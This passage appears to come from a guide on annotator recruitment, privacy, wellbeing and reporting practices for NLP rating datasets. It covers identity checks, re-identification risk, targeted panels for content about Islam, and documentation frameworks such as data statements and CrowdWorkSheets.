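Checking who people are conflicts with protecting their privacy, but a team can verify an identity without storing it. For the study *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), researchers held five-minute video calls to confirm the identity of deaf and hard-of-hearing people who had signed up online, and kept none of the identity information.

Published traits can also reveal who a rater is. Three parties, two genders, three age groups and four racial groups make 72 combinations. With 84 raters, each combination has barely more than one person on average, so a colleague who knows that someone took part could probably find that person's opinions on religion. The team can publish broader categories, or publish each rater's party but only totals for the other traits.

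A varied pool can still include very few people from a small group. If one person in 50 is Muslim, a pool of 84 will include about two Muslims, and their ratings would have to represent the views of all Muslims in the labels for the 40 replies about Islam. A separate panel of 28 Muslims rating only those replies would add 1,120 ratings. The team should still report how much the panel disagreed, because members of a group often read the same text differently.

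Targeted assignment also gives the most hostile material to the people it attacks. In a collection of 10,000 replies with the same share about Islam, having three Muslim raters label each of those 1,600 replies would require 4,800 ratings, or 171 per panel member. Parrish and colleagues note that needing fewer ratings reduces the psychological harm of reading abuse, which is true in total but not necessarily for each person. A larger panel would reduce the number of hostile replies each person reads. The team can also warn raters about the content, limit session length, and let them skip a reply or stop without losing pay.

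Rastogi and colleagues caution that ratings alone are not enough to decide who should judge which content. They argue that researchers should involve the people affected by a harm even if the data do not show them to be unusually sensitive to it. A purely statistical rule like the one in diversity-aware annotation could leave them out.

### What to report

Few papers describe their annotators well enough for readers to check any of these choices. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. About 90% of the tasks had some information on recruitment, but only 34% had published guidelines and 19% had information on training. Authors reported annotators' gender for 8.3% of the tasks from 2022 to 2025, age for 7.3% and political orientation for 0.7%.

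The low figure for politics is less worrying because many of the tasks, such as rating the fluency of a translation, have little to do with politics. Reporting of gender and age has improved from about 1% in the previous four years. The Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist for authors in 2022, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate effect. Reporting was already improving before the checklist, and it improved more slowly afterwards.

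In 2018, Bender and Friedman proposed the data statement, in which authors explain why they chose the texts, which variety of language the texts use, who wrote them and in what situation. For both the annotators and the people who wrote the guidelines, authors also report age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. The list doesn't include political views, so the team with 250 replies would need to add them.

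CrowdWorkSheets, which Díaz and colleagues published in 2022, is a list of questions about the whole annotation process. Dataset creators explain which parts of the task are subjective, whose perspectives they sought or excluded, which platform they used and what they paid. They describe how they judged quality, whether they analysed disagreement, and how the individual ratings relate to the final labels. They also say what risks the annotators faced and whether annotators can later withdraw their data.

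For the 250 replies, the team could divide its records as follows:

| Record | Keep privately | Publish |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | With exact times and order | Every rating, with a random code for each rater |
| Traits and attitudes | Full answers, for as long as the analysis needs them | Broad categories or group totals |
| Identity checks | Nothing after the check | The method and how many people failed |
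| Excluded raters | Their ratings and the reason for exclusion | The same, clearly marked, with counts by group |
| Task | All versions of the instructions | Final instructions, pay, platform and dates |

Researchers often lose or withhold the ratings of people they exclude. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their test of quality filters, but only two were still available and included both several ratings per item and the answers of known bad raters. Without the excluded ratings, nobody else can check whether a team removed careless people or people who disagreed.
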